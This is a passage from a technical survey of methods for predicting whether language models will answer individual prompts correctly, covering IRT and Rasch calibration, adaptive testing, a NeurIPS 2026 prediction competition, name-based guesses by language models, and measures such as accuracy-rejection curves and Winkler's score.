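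With ordinary calibration and one ability per language model, the Rasch model had an average AUC of 0.85 on the training data and 0.83 on the test data. Using a separate ability for each dataset raised these to 0.89 and 0.87. The test data was a random 20% of the recorded answers, so the difficulties had already been estimated from other language models' answers to the same questions. The 0.83 therefore measures how well the Rasch model fills missing cells, not how well it predicts empty columns. Truong and colleagues also found that much of the predictive power came from the difficulties rather than the abilities.

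The evidence for difficulties predicted from text is less direct, because Truong and colleagues did not correlate them with difficulties estimated from answers. They compared calibration with each kind of difficulty by AUC and by how well the resulting abilities matched the models' average scores. The two calibrations scored similarly on both measures on all the datasets.

The match in abilities is weak evidence that the predicted difficulties are accurate. When models answer the same questions, Rasch ability rises with the number of correct answers whatever the difficulties are, so it would track the average score even if the difficulties were badly wrong. The AUC is more informative, but it pools many models, so some of it comes from knowing which models are strong. A more direct test would be to set aside some calibrated prompts and correlate their predicted difficulties with their calibrated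 ones.

*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) tested text-based predictions separately for each model, on 11 datasets from the same collections. Its predictor gives each model several abilities and uses a small neural network to turn a question's embedding into the question's properties. For a given model, it ranked unseen questions well when they came from the dataset it was trained on, but AUCs were much closer to 0.5 when they came from another dataset. These figures are the 90th percentile across models, so nine models in ten did no better. The predictor's rankings of models on a given question held up on other datasets more often.

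Fixing the form of the predictor doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem, because the difficulty still comes from an embedding. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (2026) warns that texts with similar meanings don't necessarily separate test takers in similar ways.

### What the comparison with plain averages shows

Truong and colleagues argue that IRT describes a model more reliably than its average score on a subset of questions. In one experiment, they computed a model's Rasch score and average score on 50 questions, then used each to predict its answers on a separate set of 50. The Rasch score had an AUC of 0.78 and the average score 0.5, which they describe as equivalent to random guessing.

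The average always has an AUC of 0.5 because it gives every question the same prediction. But if a model gets 70% of both sets right, the average exactly predicts the model's score on the second set.

The AUC of 0.78 doesn't test the ability estimate either. For a single model, $\sigma(\theta - z)$ ranks questions by difficulty whatever the value of $\theta$, so any other ability estimate would have produced the same AUC. The result shows that questions that were hard for past models tend to be hard for this one too. The share of past models that solved each question would have been a fairer baseline.

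A different experiment supports IRT more strongly. For each dataset, Truong and colleagues drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions and scored a model that had not been used in calibration. The average scores formed two clusters, one entirely above the model's score on the full dataset and one entirely below it. The Rasch estimates covered the full-data value. IRT can therefore compare models that answered question sets of different difficulty, which raw averages can't do.

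Adjusting for difficulty is less useful when every new model answers the same reference set. On Civil Comments, a toxicity dataset, Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between Rasch ability and average score, and both measures rank the models in the same order. Having a subset that is easier or harder than the full benchmark is less of a problem with random selection, since the subset's expected average equals the benchmark's average.

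### Choosing prompts one at a time

Once the difficulties are known, the reference prompts can be chosen one at a time. This is adaptive testing, in which each answer updates the estimate of $\theta$ used to choose the next prompt. The usual rule is to choose the prompt with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer narrows the estimate. In the Rasch model it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, so the most informative prompt is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of $\theta$.

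Take the earlier model with $\theta = 0.80$ and three possible next prompts:

| Difficulty | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The method picks the second prompt. A correct answer raises the ability estimate to 1.36, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.14. If the model includes discrimination $d$, the information becomes $d^2p(1-p)$, which favours prompts that separate models sharply.

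The preprint by Truong and colleagues reports that this can take 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer. Its introduction describes the reduction as "to 53% on average and up to 86%", but the body of the paper gives the intended meaning. The published version reports reductions of 50% and 82%. The target was a reliability of 95%, meaning that error accounts for only 5% of the variation in estimated abilities.

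Truong and colleagues simulated the test takers in this experiment by drawing 200 abilities from a normal distribution and generating answers from the Rasch formula. The savings are therefore what one would get if language models behaved exactly as the formula assumes, with no specialised skills, and if the difficulties contained no errors.

Adaptive testing reportedly reached 95% reliability after 31 questions on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, which also looks too good. Each question contributes at most 0.25 to the information, so $n$ perfectly matched questions leave an error variance of $4/n$. If abilities have a variance of 1, reliability can be at most about $n/(n+4)$, which is 0.89 for 31 questions and reaches 0.95 only at 76. Reaching 95% with 31 questions would require the estimated abilities to be much more spread out than the simulated ones.

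Adaptive testing also needs a large bank of prompts. With only 50 AIR-Bench questions to choose from, it soon ran out of questions near the right difficulty and missed the target. Truong and colleagues therefore trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. The new questions came within 0.15 units of the requested difficulty on average, but this was estimated with the difficulty predictor rather than from models' answers. In a small check with eight real test models, ability on the generated questions had a correlation of 0.81 with ability on the original AIR-Bench questions.

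In a test on real answers, Truong and colleagues found that adaptive selection estimated the ability of Llama 3.1 8B on Civil Comments more accurately than random selection, but that result covers only one model and one dataset. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* provides much broader evidence, from checkpoints saved during the training of six models. One of its tests used scores on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that measures the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, its predictions were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for a competing method. Expressing results as abilities made the predictions more accurate, while adaptive selection mainly made the scores fluctuate less from one checkpoint to the next.

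She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tried several methods on a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. They calibrated on 287 earlier runs of a 519-question benchmark and tested on 287 later ones. These are the average errors in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points:

| Questions run | Random | Fixed set, spread over difficulties | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
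|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With 100 questions, adaptive testing with one ability was hardly better than a random draw. The version with several abilities did much better, probably because it selects questions about whichever abilities are still uncertain. She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed sets, which are simpler to operate. Adaptive testing has to grade each answer before choosing the next question, which is awkward when a task takes minutes or a person does the grading.

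It also rules out the assessors from the earlier sections, because their input has one column per reference prompt. If each new model answers different prompts, those columns are mostly empty, and only a summary such as $\theta$ can describe the model.

### The WILD study

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) report the largest test across many kinds of task. In their dataset, WILD, 65 models each answered the same 109,564 prompts, which come from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models.

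Their predictor gives each model a general ability, which applies to every prompt, and two other abilities. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the predictor to 55 models and tested it on the other ten. Each test model answered a few prompts from 16 tasks, and the predictor then estimated the model's score on 112 other tasks. The prompts were chosen adaptively to reduce the overall uncertainty of the predictions. The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 answers and below 6 after 128.

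Part of that error is unavoidable because each task score comes from 128 prompts. If a model's true success rate is 50%, a forecast of exactly 50% would still differ from the measured score by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

The 112 tasks were new only to the test models. The 55 training models had answered every prompt in those tasks, and the predictor estimated the prompts' difficulties from those answers, without using the prompts' text. The study shows that 16 well-chosen answers are enough to place a new model among past ones and predict its scores on established benchmarks accurately. For a benchmark that nobody has run, the difficulties would have to be estimated from the text, which has the problems that Shang and colleagues found.

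Krumdick and colleagues also accounted for the length of the prompts and answers. One of their table-reading prompts costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions. Dividing each prompt's information by its expected number of tokens cut the tokens needed to get below 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Picking the cheapest prompts worked much worse because those prompts provide too little information about a model.

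### When one ability is too few

Within a single benchmark, one ability is usually enough. When Krumdick and colleagues predicted a model's score on a task from 16 answers to that task, the error was 5.39 points with one ability and 5.46 with several. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* got better results with one ability per benchmark than with several abilities or with a single ability shared by all its benchmarks.

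Across benchmarks, one factor still explains most of the differences between models. It accounts for almost 70% of the variance in WILD and 79.4% of the variance in the frontier-model scores that *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyses. These figures largely reflect the gap between strong and weak models. The remaining 20% or 30% may matter more when choosing between two models of similar overall strength. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes each model by a single capability number, but it cites an analysis in which the second factor was "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

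The problem is clearest with specialised models. The hardest model to predict in WILD was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which was built for mathematics. The version with several abilities greatly reduced the prediction error for this model after only 16 answers. For most other models, the two versions were about equally good at that point, but after 128 answers the version with several abilities was better for nearly all of them.

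Predicting results on safety benchmarks requires estimating more than one ability per model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. Models that score higher on refusing harmful requests tend to score lower on answering harmless ones, because they refuse more of both. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to either score, so an average over all three would predict none of them well.

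One can check for this by estimating $\theta$ separately from the reference results on two kinds of prompt, such as arithmetic and law. With 50 well-matched prompts of each kind, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.4. If the gap is more than 0.8, it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model needs two abilities.

### Compared with an unrestricted classifier

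The main advantage of the fixed formula is that a Rasch predictor estimates only one number for each model, so it can't memorise a separate pattern for every past model. The text side of Truong and colleagues' version has about 4,100 weights, compared with 102,400 in the routing formula described earlier. Past models also don't all need to have answered the same reference prompts, which makes it easier to use pooled records and replace leaked prompts.

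Overfitting to the training datasets remains possible on the text side, as with any classifier that uses embeddings.

The fixed formula also extrapolates more sensibly to a new model stronger than all past ones. Beyond the range of their training data, decision trees make the same prediction as at the edge of that range, whereas $\sigma(\theta - z)$ keeps rising with ability $\theta$. This helps only if some reference prompts are hard enough for the new model to fail. If it solves them all, the estimate of its ability depends largely on the prior assumption about abilities.

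A more flexible predictor has an advantage when many answers are available. In WILD, the closest method to an unrestricted classifier was a regression, trained separately for each task, that predicted the task score directly from a model's answers. On a single task with 16 answers, its error was 6.33 points, about one point higher than that of the IRT versions. When predicting other tasks from a fixed selection of prompts, it became more accurate than the IRT versions at 1,024 answers. Shang and colleagues compared their predictor with separate regressions for each model, which had thousands of answers per model on the larger datasets. The better method for ranking models on a question depended on the dataset.

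Ability estimates are also easier to interpret than a classifier's output. Truong and colleagues report the AIR-Bench abilities of four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where higher means safer: 0.79 for March 2023, 0.99 for June, 0.02 for November and −0.63 for the version numbered 0125. OpenAI released that last version in January 2024, so safety declined over the last two updates. Truong and colleagues mistakenly date it to January 2023 and conclude that safety first improved and then fell.

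With 8 or 18 past models, a Rasch predictor is a sensible baseline for more flexible assessors to beat. A classifier can also combine the two designs by using the estimated abilities instead of the 100 reference results and adding the predicted difficulty as a prompt feature. The difficulty could also come from annotated demand scales.

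## Predicting from very few answers or none

The predictors described so far use a few dozen answers from the new model, and most also learn from past models' answers to the same or similar prompts. A newly published benchmark may have no recorded answers from past models, and the new model may have answered only a handful of its prompts, or none.

The first thing to estimate is then how well the model will do on the benchmark as a whole. If its true success rate is $a$ and a predictor gives every prompt the same probability $p$, the expected Brier score is

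$$a(1-a) + (p-a)^2$$

If a model will get 70% of prompts right, predicting 0.5 for every prompt scores 0.25, predicting 0.65 scores 0.2125, and predicting 0.7 scores 0.21. A rough guess at the success rate therefore gives nearly all the improvement that knowing the exact rate would. Scoring below 0.21 requires telling easy prompts from hard ones.

### The NeurIPS 2026 competition

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition tests this case. Stanford AIMS Lab runs it, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted it as one of its 16 competitions for 2026. The organisers call each tested combination of model and settings a subject. For each subject and question, a submitted program receives the question's text and facts about the subject, such as its name, maker and release date, and estimates the probability of a correct answer. If the subject attempted a question three times, all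 three results count.

The organisers randomly assigned benchmarks to a public training pool and a hidden test pool. The training data come from AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, which lists 92.1 million graded responses from 781 AI systems on 270 benchmarks. Participants submit code, which the organisers run on the hidden benchmarks. The code may query approved language models but can't search the web.

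For each subject and benchmark, the platform randomly splits the questions in half and scores predictions only on the second half. It shows the program questions from the first half one at a time, and the program chooses whether to see the subject's grade or skip the question permanently. The program can see up to 31 grades per subject and benchmark, along with those revealed for other subjects in the same run.

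The platform computes the Brier score after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed grades, always on the same questions. It combines the six scores into one number, the area under the learning curve (ALC):

$$\text{ALC} = \frac{B_0 + 2\,(B_1 + B_3 + B_7 + B_{15}) + B_{31}}{10}$$

The weights come from plotting each score $B_n$ at $\log_2(n+1)$, which spaces the six budgets evenly from 0 to 5. Straight lines join the points, and the ALC is the average height of the curve. The two end points get half the weight of the others because each touches only one line. On this scale, the step from no answers to one counts as much as the step from 15 to 31, and half the total weight falls on predictions made with three answers or fewer. Always predicting 0.5 gives an ALC of 0.25.

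Submissions closed on 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, and NeurIPS holds its competition sessions on 11 and 12 December. As of 5 December, the organisers had not announced final results or winning methods. Teams have published scores from runs during the competition, but each run drew a new sample of subjects and benchmarks. One team may have drawn easier cases than another, so we can't use these scores to rank the methods. The final evaluation uses the same hidden sample for every team.

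### Counting answers from a weak starting point

The entry by Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, ignores the text of the questions. They assume that each system has a single unknown success rate on each benchmark, which is its probability of answering any given question correctly. Their starting belief about this rate is a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with a mean $m$ and a weight $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ concentrates the curve around $m$.

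The Beta distribution is convenient because updating it only requires counting. After $s$ correct answers out of $n$, the new belief is another Beta distribution, with mean

$$\frac{\kappa m + s}{\kappa + n}$$

The starting belief thus counts as $\kappa$ extra answers, of which a share $m$ are correct. Ergun and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 2 and computed $m$ from 17.7 million public responses, weighting each benchmark equally. Their submitted table has a separate mean for each of 301 models and an overall mean of 0.507 for the rest.

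On 79 public pairs of system and benchmark, the Brier score fell quickly at first and then slowly:

| Graded answers | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.200 | 0.187 | 0.178 | 0.174 |

These scores give an ALC of 0.2003. Starting every system at 0.5 gave 0.1996, so the public responses didn't help here. One reason is that 46 of the 79 pairs had no usable mean for the model and used the overall mean instead. The weight mattered more, and setting $\kappa = 32$ raised the ALC to 0.229, because the starting belief then outweighs even 31 answers. In the method's single run on the competition's hidden benchmarks, the ALC was 0.188.

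After 31 answers, little of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the success rate. When $\kappa = 2$, a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/(n+3)$, which accounts for about 0.005 of the final error of 0.174. Nearly all the rest comes from treating every question alike.

### A language model's guess as the starting point

Shan and colleagues use the same kind of update but get the starting point from a language model. They ask Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 what share of the benchmark's questions the system will answer correctly. The prompt contains up to eight of the questions and the system's name, maker, release date, harness and reasoning effort. It also contains eight examples from public benchmarks, each with some questions, a system and its accuracy.

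They then move the guess $q$ a quarter of the way towards one half, which limits the damage from a bad guess, and count the result $m$ as four answers:

$$m = 0.5 + 0.75\,(q - 0.5), \qquad \text{estimate} = \frac{s + 4m}{n + 4}$$

Suppose Claude guesses 0.70, which becomes 0.65. If the system then answers one of three questions correctly, the estimate is (1 + 2.6) / 7, or 0.51. After 12 correct answers out of 31, it is (12 + 2.6) / 35, or 0.42. Here is the same example with the Beta update that starts at 0.5 and has a weight of 2:

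| Correct answers | Share correct | Start at 0.5, weight 2 | Start at Claude's guess, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 12 of 31 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Claude's guess has 57% of the weight after three answers and 11% after 31. The full predictor adjusts this estimate using Claude's ratings of each question's difficulty, other systems' revealed grades, and the system's own grades on questions with similar wording.

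Shan and colleagues measure the accuracy of the guesses by how many graded answers would be needed to estimate a system's success rate equally well. They calculate the estimate from graded answers as $(s+1)/(n+2)$, where $s$ is the number of successes in $n$ answers. This is the Beta update starting at 0.5 with a weight of 2. For a system with a true success rate of 70%, the formula's typical error is 0.20 with no answers or one, 0.17 with four and 0.14 with eight.

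The guesses had a typical error of 0.17 on 277 cases from public benchmarks in the competition's training data, where a case is one system on one benchmark. That makes them worth four answers, with a 90% interval of 0 to 10. On 400 cases from benchmarks the team downloaded after its final submission, the typical error was 0.13 and the guesses were worth eight answers.

The guesses also helped on the hidden benchmarks. Over five trial runs that used the guesses without the difficulty ratings, the pooled Brier score before the first answer was 0.199, with a 90% interval from 0.166 to 0.227. A constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.250 on any sample, so it is a fair baseline. The guess lowered the error in 33 of the 39 cases.

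The trial runs don't show whether the guess improves the ALC. It ranged from 0.159 to 0.195 in those five runs and from 0.158 to 0.170 in three earlier runs without the guess, but the runs drew different systems. A simulation on public benchmarks gave every version of the predictor the same cases:

| Version | Brier score before first answer | ALC |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only, from 0.5 with weight 2 | 0.250 | 0.2020 |
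| Full predictor without the language model | 0.250 | 0.2012 |
| With difficulty ratings only | 0.244 | 0.1992 |
| With Claude's guess only | 0.221 | 0.1941 |
| With both | 0.216 | 0.1924 |

Counting alone accounts for most of the improvement over 0.25. The rest of the predictor lowers the ALC by a further 5%, mostly because of the guess. This gain may be overstated, because the team developed its method on these benchmarks. On eight benchmarks with named systems that the team had not used in development, the guess made no measurable difference on average. It lowered the ALC by 0.021 on one and raised it by 0.023 on another.

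The benefit also fades quickly. In another simulation, Shan and colleagues started the predictor from 0.5, Claude's guess or the system's true accuracy. After about seven answers, the three versions had almost the same error. With a good starting point, the error rose at first because the predictor gave the first few answers too much weight.

### What the guess draws on

Nearly all the useful information comes from the system's name. Claude put 81.7% of pairs of systems in the right order when it had only their names and five sample questions, and 82.0% with the full description. On a sample of 71 cases, hiding the name, maker and release date raised the typical error from 0.141 to 0.211, close to the 0.217 from always guessing 50%.

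The name contains some of this information. Shan and colleagues fitted a regression to features such as the version number, the parameter count, words like "mini" and "pro", the maker and the release date. The regression ordered 74.4% of the pairs correctly, about 7 percentage points fewer than Claude did from the names alone. So Claude must be using something it learned about particular systems, such as their published results or what people have written about them.

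A system's results on other benchmarks are a poor guide to its accuracy on a new one. Using a system's general level on other public benchmarks as a starting guess gave a typical error of 0.203, slightly worse than always guessing 50%. Adding the level of other systems on the target benchmark reduced the error to 0.143, so the missing information was mostly how hard the benchmark was. An assessor faces the same problem, because reference results show a model's strength but not the difficulty of a new benchmark.

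The guesses become less reliable for systems released after the language model's training data ends. GPT-4.1's data ends in June 2024. For systems released before then, it ordered 21 percentage points more pairs correctly than a rule that ranks newer systems higher, but for later systems it ordered 4 points fewer. On a public table of scores from the research group Epoch AI, Claude's lead over the same rule shrank from 16 points to 8. The regression on name features lost about as much as Claude, so part of the decline is because newer systems are harder to order by any such method.

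On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training cutoff, its lead over ordering by release date was only 2 points, with a 90% interval from −1 to 6. An early estimate would be most useful for a new system on a new benchmark, where the evidence for these guesses is weakest. For the newer systems in Epoch's table, published scores on other benchmarks gave the best ordering, with 83% of pairs correct. This is a reason to run a new model on a reference set even when a language model can guess its strength.

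Language models are also much better at judging how accurate a system is than how difficult a question is. On four of five large benchmarks, all but a test of factual recall, Claude's guesses explained 69 to 91% of the differences in accuracy between systems, while its ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences in difficulty between questions. This fits the simulation, where the difficulty ratings added little. The demand ratings described earlier probably work better because a classifier has thousands of graded answers from which to learn what each level means for a given model, whereas here it would have at most 31.

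### Forecasts from a description of the task

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, vary the benchmark and keep the model nearly fixed, forecasting only the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They collected 2,290 reported scores from 1,519 papers and paired each with a description of the task, the data and the testing method, leaving out the dataset's name and any results. The forecaster uses no questions from the dataset, so it can predict a score before anyone has built the benchmark.

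For scores in 2025 papers, GPT-5's forecasts had an average error of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the average score. Two regression methods trained on embeddings of the descriptions did little better than that baseline, with errors of 21.2 and 21.4 points, which is another sign that knowing what a task is about is not enough to know how hard it is. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points on 140 forecasts, compared with 21.7 for predicting the average.

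GPT-5's training data might have included some of the results, so Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results from newly released papers. The error was 15.0 points, which suggests that memorization doesn't explain most of its success.

Forecasts were better at identifying the harder of two tasks than at predicting exact scores. When a paper reported results on several parts of one dataset under the same conditions, GPT-5 ranked the parts by score much better than chance, and it was more reliable when the scores were far apart.

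In about a third of the 100 worst forecasts, the forecaster predicted a score too close to that of random guessing. In another third, it underestimated how a model's errors accumulate over several steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 59% of five-step problems.

An average error of 15 points is too large for a benchmark score. A few graded answers would give a similarly accurate estimate, but the forecast needs no questions or answer key. Park and colleagues propose using it to decide which benchmarks are worth building, and say that it doesn't replace running them.

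### Reputation and evaluation

In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), which announced an earlier round of the contest, the organisers treat evaluation as a form of prediction and ask, "can we infer the rest?" On that view, a system's name is as legitimate an input as any other if it lowers the prediction error. A system's reputation also rests partly on earlier tests, so predicting from it reuses their results.

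Model and benchmark names can improve predictions even when other scores are available. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) had GPT-5.5 predict missing benchmark scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them. Their own matrix-completion method, which uses no names, had an error of 4.6. They caution that real names may let GPT-5.5 recall published scores instead of predicting them.

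The main objection is that a prediction based on a model's name can't reflect anything the model does. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimated safety on AIR-Bench fell sharply over two updates while its name barely changed. A guess based on reputation would probably have missed the decline, and finding such changes is a large part of why people test new versions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly say of their own method that only an actual run can reveal a model's particular weaknesses, signs that the questions were in its training data, and how well it handles unfamiliar data.

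One can use the update formula to calculate how much a system's reputation still affects its estimate after some answers. Suppose two systems give identical answers, but Claude guesses 0.90 for the one with the better reputation and 0.30 for the other. After shrinking, the guesses are 0.80 and 0.35. The estimates differ by 45 percentage points before the first answer, 16 after seven answers and 5 after 31.

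A gap like that is acceptable to a company choosing which three of twenty systems to test, since it will then test those three. On a leaderboard it would be unfair, and in a safety decision it could hide the problem the test was meant to find. A prediction made before the model has answered any questions only forecasts an evaluation's result. Once there are some answers, anyone reporting an estimate can also publish the initial guess, its weight and the number of correct answers, so that readers can remove the effect of the model's name.

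Shan and colleagues also suggest using the guesses to judge benchmarks. On seven public benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, Claude's guesses explained between 50% and 89% of the true differences in accuracy between systems. The higher this share, the less a benchmark adds to what people could already guess about well-known systems. All the benchmarks and systems predate Claude's training cutoff, so some of the guesses' success may come from published results in its training data.

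## Checking predictions on single prompts

All these predictors should be checked by comparing their probabilities with graded answers that were not used to build them. For an assessor, those are the test models' answers to the test prompts, and some of those prompts should come from datasets left out of training. This test is best repeated with different datasets left out, since any one dataset may be unusually easy or hard to predict.

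### Four predictors to compare with

An AUC of 0.75 or a Brier score of 0.18 is hard to judge by itself. Four other predictors make it easier to interpret:

| Predictor | What it uses | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The new model's average | The model's share of correct answers on a sample of prompts, given as the prediction for every prompt | The assessor can tell easy prompts from hard ones |
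| One that ignores the new model | Past models' grades and the prompt features | The reference results add useful information about this model |
| One trained only on the reference results | The new model's 100 graded answers and the features of those prompts | The past models' records help |
| A specific assessor | The new model's grades on all the training prompts | Past models' records and 100 answers are worth more than thousands of the new model's own answers |

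Predicting the average for every prompt always gives an AUC of 0.5, so that comparison has to use the Brier score. The average should come from a random sample. A deliberately hard reference set would make the average too low, which would exaggerate the assessor's advantage over it.

Both measures are useful when comparing an assessor with the predictor that ignores the new model. Raising all the predictions for a model equally doesn't change their AUC, so an assessor that has a better Brier score than that predictor but the same AUC has probably learned how strong the new model is, but not which prompts suit it.

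The specific assessor is more an upper limit on accuracy than a baseline. An assessor that nearly matches its accuracy does so with thousands fewer runs.

Small differences between predictors' scores can be due to the choice of test prompts. With 1,285 prompts, half of them answered correctly, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.015. Comparing two predictors prompt by prompt can reduce this noise, and Wang (2025) recommends the same method for comparing language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Suppose one predictor's Brier score is 0.006 lower than another's on those prompts, and each predictor's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. If we treat the scores as coming from separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 0.008 and could easily be due to chance. But if the differences between the two predictors' squared errors on the same prompt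 have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the standard error is 0.003, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation accounts only for the choice of prompts, not the choice of test models. Four versions of GPT-4 count as closer to one test model than to four, and testing them on more prompts doesn't change that.

### How the generic assessor did

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the AUC of their generic assessor with that of the last three predictors in the table. On the random splits, the generic assessor almost always matched or beat both the predictor that used no information about the new model and the one trained only on that model's reference results. Its AUC was always lower than the specific assessor's, but usually only slightly.

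With whole datasets withheld, AUCs generally fell and no method won consistently. One or both of the simpler predictors beat the generic assessor on four of the seven splits:

| Collection | A simpler predictor won | Neither simpler predictor won |
|---|---|---|
| KindsOfReasoning | Causal reasoning; logical, spatial and similar reasoning | Arithmetic; world knowledge and common sense |
| HELM-Lite | Mathematics; common sense, medicine and the rest of MMLU | Legal classification |

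When a simpler predictor won, every method usually did poorly, so these wins have little practical value. The exception was the HELM-Lite split that withheld common sense, medicine and the rest of MMLU, where AUCs stayed higher. Arithmetic also remained fairly predictable.

The predictor trained on 100 reference results sometimes beat even the specific assessor on withheld datasets. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the specific assessor overfitted, either because it trained on so many prompts from the familiar datasets or because they chose its classifier using validation prompts from those datasets. Their generic assessor probably had a similar problem. More data from the wrong datasets can therefore make predictions worse, and testing on familiar datasets won't reveal the problem.

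These results are old by the standards of the field. The newest test model was the January 2024 version of GPT-4, and the others, including Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, date from 2023. None was a reasoning model. Reasoning models usually run at temperatures well above 0, as Zhou and colleagues note, which makes their answers more random.

### Accepting only the promising prompts

Someone deciding which prompts to send to a model may care less about AUC than about how many prompts the model can safely handle. An accuracy-rejection curve shows this. Prompts with the lowest predicted chance of success are rejected first, and the curve plots the model's accuracy on the remaining prompts against the share rejected.

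Here are ten invented prompts, six of which the model answers correctly:

| Prediction | Outcome | Share rejected if this is the last prompt accepted | Accuracy on accepted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Correct | 90% | 100% |
| 0.90 | Correct | 80% | 100% |
| 0.85 | Correct | 70% | 100% |
| 0.80 | Correct | 60% | 100% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 0.60 | Correct | 40% | 83% |
| 0.50 | Correct | 30% | 86% |
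| 0.40 | Wrong | 20% | 75% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 10% | 67% |
| 0.20 | Wrong | 0% | 60% |

The predictably valid region is the largest share of prompts one can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen tolerance. At a 20% tolerance, it is 70% here, because accepting the top seven prompts gives one error in seven. At a 10% tolerance, it is 40%.

The area under the curve summarises the results at all tolerances, and in this example it is 0.87. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every prompt is rejected. Rejecting prompts at random would leave accuracy at about 60%, no matter how many were rejected.

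The region depends on the language model as well as the assessor. A model with 85% accuracy has a region of 100% at a 20% tolerance even without an assessor. The measure therefore works for choosing a model and an assessor together, but a large region doesn't prove that the assessor is good.

The table also makes choosing a cut-off look easier than it is, because it includes the outcomes. In practice, one has to choose the cut-off on validation prompts and then measure the error rate on different prompts. Four correct answers out of four are weak evidence of a low error rate, since a model that is right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, one needs about 59 accepted prompts with no errors.

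### Winkler's score

Winkler's score makes Brier scores comparable across language models with different success rates. It measures each prediction against the model's accuracy $c$. If the assessor predicts $a$, the prompt contributes

$$\frac{(1-c)^2-(1-a)^2}{\beta}\ \text{ for a success}, \qquad \frac{c^2-a^2}{\beta}\ \text{ for a failure}$$

where $\beta$ is $(1-c)^2$ if $a$ is above $c$, and $c^2$ otherwise. The numerator is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting $c$. The denominator is the largest reduction possible for a prediction on that side of $c$. The score is the average over all prompts, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting $c$ and negative for anything worse.

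In the ten-prompt example, $c$ is 0.6. The first prompt contributes (0.16 − 0.0025) / 0.16, or 0.98. The fifth, a confident mistake, contributes (0.36 − 0.49) / 0.16, or −0.81. The average over all ten is 0.47.

For very accurate models, the score heavily penalizes overconfidence. If $c$ is 0.9 and the assessor predicts 0.99 for a prompt the model fails, that prompt contributes −17, which cancels 17 perfect predictions. A low score may therefore come from a handful of prompts, which is worth checking.

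### PredictaBoard

*PredictaBoard* applies these measures to 41 language models. It trains twelve specific assessors for each model, one for each combination of four kinds of prompt features (OpenAI embeddings, Word2Vec, FastText and word counts) and three classifiers (XGBoost and two versions of logistic regression), which gives 492 pairs of model and assessor. The training prompts come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question. The test prompts are other MMLU-Pro questions and, for the 38 models with results on it, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

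Even on MMLU-Pro, most assessors did about as well as guessing or always predicting the model's accuracy. The best had AUCs near 0.7 and Winkler scores near 0.15. Each assessor was trained on many answers from the model it was assessing, so a shortage of reference answers doesn't explain the weak results.

The choice of language models explains part of this. Many of the 41 are small, including a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and four altered versions of Mistral 7B. No assessor for a low-accuracy model had a Winkler score above zero, and for these models the OpenAI embeddings did worse than word counts. Weak models may mostly guess, and if so, a richer description of the prompt only gives the classifier more noise to fit. For the accurate models, the OpenAI embeddings did best. A typical result over all 41 models therefore understates how well one can predict a strong model.

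XGBoost had the worst Winkler scores, which suggests poor calibration. This matters for the generic assessor too, because most of its winning setups used XGBoost and were selected by AUC, which doesn't measure calibration.

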